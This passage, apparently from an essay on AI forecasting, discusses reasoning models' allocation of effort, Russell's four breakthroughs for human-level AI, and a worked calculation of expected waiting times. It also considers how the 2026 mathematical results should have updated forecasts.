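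The Claude 5.5 models therefore had the necessary ability but did not use it at the default setting. This is a limit, and so is the tendency of models in the exam study to work through questions in the printed order. But the two strongest models did well without a special setting, so the first limit may shrink as models improve. Those two models may be better at judging how much thought the task needs, or they may need less thought to do it.

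The three explanations therefore apply to different levels of control. Reinforcement learning produced much of what Russell had asked for within a chain of thought. Models are bad at allocating effort among problems and agents, but money and human direction have often made up for this. Where neither is available, better control would still make existing models more useful.

### What should a forecaster have concluded?

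In a podcast episode recorded in January 2026, Rob Wiblin recalled that the reasoning models o1 and o3 had led many people in early 2025 to expect transformative AI soon. Later that year, forecasts shifted to dates even further away than those expected before reasoning models appeared. The mathematical results of 2026 came after both of these sharp changes.

Suppose a forecaster in 2024 accepted Russell's list of four breakthroughs, gave each an average waiting time of ten years, and assumed that they would arrive independently and with the same chance in every year. The first of the four would arrive after 10/4 years on average, the next after another 10/3, and so on. The average wait for all four would be

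10/4 + 10/3 + 10/2 + 10/1 = 20.8 years

If reasoning models completely supplied one of the four breakthroughs, the average wait for all three others would be 18.3 years, only two and a half years shorter than the wait for all four.

The conclusion changes if the breakthroughs are not independent. If a single method delivered all four together, with the same average wait of ten years, the forecast would be ten years instead of 20.8. The forecaster should therefore have asked whether reinforcement learning on chains of thought was also helping with the rest of the list. One sign that it might be was that the agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem divided a very long task into useful parts. This somewhat resembles discovering high-level actions, the breakthrough Russell considered most important.

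The forecaster should also have become less confident that AI progress required the breakthroughs on the list. Russell listed what human-level AI would need, so the proofs of 2026 don't refute him. They show that a system can go far beyond what most people can do in one field while one of those breakthroughs is only partly complete. Anyone who thought AI had to be fully able to manage its own thinking before it could make important discoveries would have expected those discoveries too late.
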